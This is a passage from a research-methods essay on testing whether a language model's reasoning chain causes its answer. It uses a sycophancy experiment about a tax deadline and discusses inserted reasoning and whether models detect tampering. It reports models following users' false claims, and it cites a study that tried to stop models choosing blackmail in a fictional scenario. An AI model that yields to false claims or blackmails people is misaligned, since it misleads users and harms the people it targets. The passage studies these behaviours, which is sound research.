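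Some of the pull may be a reasonable response to evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a false claim and told them how often its source had been right before. The models followed the claim more often when the stated record was better. The user's false claims also shifted answers about as much when only a private grader would see the answers as when the user would, so the models were probably not just trying to please the user. In the tax experiment, the prompt could state that the user's past claims about deadlines were no more accurate than chance. Any remaining pull would then be harder to justify as a response to evidence.

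Switching reasoning off may also change the leaning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that instructing Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step moved its leaning away from the user's answer before it had written any reasoning. The researcher should therefore measure the pull again in reasoning mode, by forcing an answer at the start. Boppana and colleagues do something similar when they convert the model's scores for the option letters into probabilities. If the two measures lead to different coefficients, the result depends on the mode and not just on the heuristic.

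Random error in the measured pull would make b<sub>1</sub> look too small, and so make the reasoning seem to influence the output more than it does. Measuring the pull with several paraphrases of the question would reduce this error.

The measure could also make the main prediction true by definition. If the reasoning budget is zero, the final output is the no-reasoning answer, so the pull will predict it almost perfectly whichever view is right. The low-budget condition therefore needs chains of reasoning that are short but still reach a conclusion.

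### Chains that differ in more than length

A long chain usually contains more arguments than a short one. If the model resists the user's remark better with the long chain, that may be because the chain contains a stronger case rather than because the model had more room to reason. The researcher can check this by inserting both chains after the same question without the remark.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *Thought Branches* that would work here. They took chains that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint, but that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and added progressively longer parts of each chain after it. The hinted answer gradually became more common. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies this method to 40 chains, cutting them every four sentences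 and drawing 30 answers at each cut. For the tax question, the researcher would compare short and long chains that support 31 January about equally when the user's remark is left out. If the long chains still kept the model on that answer more often once the remark was restored, it would be less likely that they did so by making a stronger case for it.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that forcing the model to write more may push it outside the kind of text it saw in training. It would be safer to collect short and long reasoning chains that the model wrote without being forced to a particular length.

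### Text that looks foreign to the model

An edit to a model's reasoning can have little effect because the model would never have written it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or pointed out consequences. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts changed the outcome very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. An experiment with handwritten conclusions could therefore underestimate b<sub>2</sub> and wrongly support the view that the model decides first.

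Some models can also recognise inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted reasoning that argued against a model's stable preferences, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its preference 48.6% of the time. When asked whether any text had been inserted, it identified about 35% of the inserted reasoning, with no false alarms. But it often returned to its preference without recognising the insertion, and often went along with inserted reasoning that it did recognise.

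The model could thus return to its original answer because it treats the text as foreign, or just because of the pull that the experiment is meant to measure. One control is to insert another model's chain that supports the original answer. If the model rejects even that, the foreign style is probably responsible. The researcher can also ask the model whether its reasoning was tampered with. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers a question and then judges whether researchers wrote the beginning of its response. In the tax experiment, the researcher should ask about tampering only after the model has given the date, because an earlier warning could change how it treats the chain.

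### Rates near the limits and hidden reasoning

An effect is hard to see when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 98.2% to only 99.3%. With 100 runs per condition, the researcher would probably miss the second change. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, when o3-mini reasoned, it followed a user's suggestion on only 1.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, which leaves almost no failures to explain.

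Macar and colleagues used only questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least 10 points, and the medical study required more than 20. The tax experiment would need a similar rule, partly because the model has to produce some chains with each conclusion. The results would then apply to questions on which the model's answers vary, but might not apply to those it nearly always gets right. When the probabilities of the two dates are available, the researcher should analyse those instead of counting answers.

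The experimenter must also be able to read and replace the model's raw reasoning. Islam and colleagues could restore the reasoning of only three of their five models, because the providers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral-Small-4 didn't allow it. A summary of the reasoning isn't enough, since it may leave out the conclusion or make it sound firmer than it was in the original.

The new chain would have to go in the model's thinking, because placing it in the visible answer would test something else. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats a reasoning model's thinking and the explanation it then writes as separate variables, since either may affect the answer. Outside researchers would therefore need models with public weights, while AI companies could run the experiment on their own strongest models.
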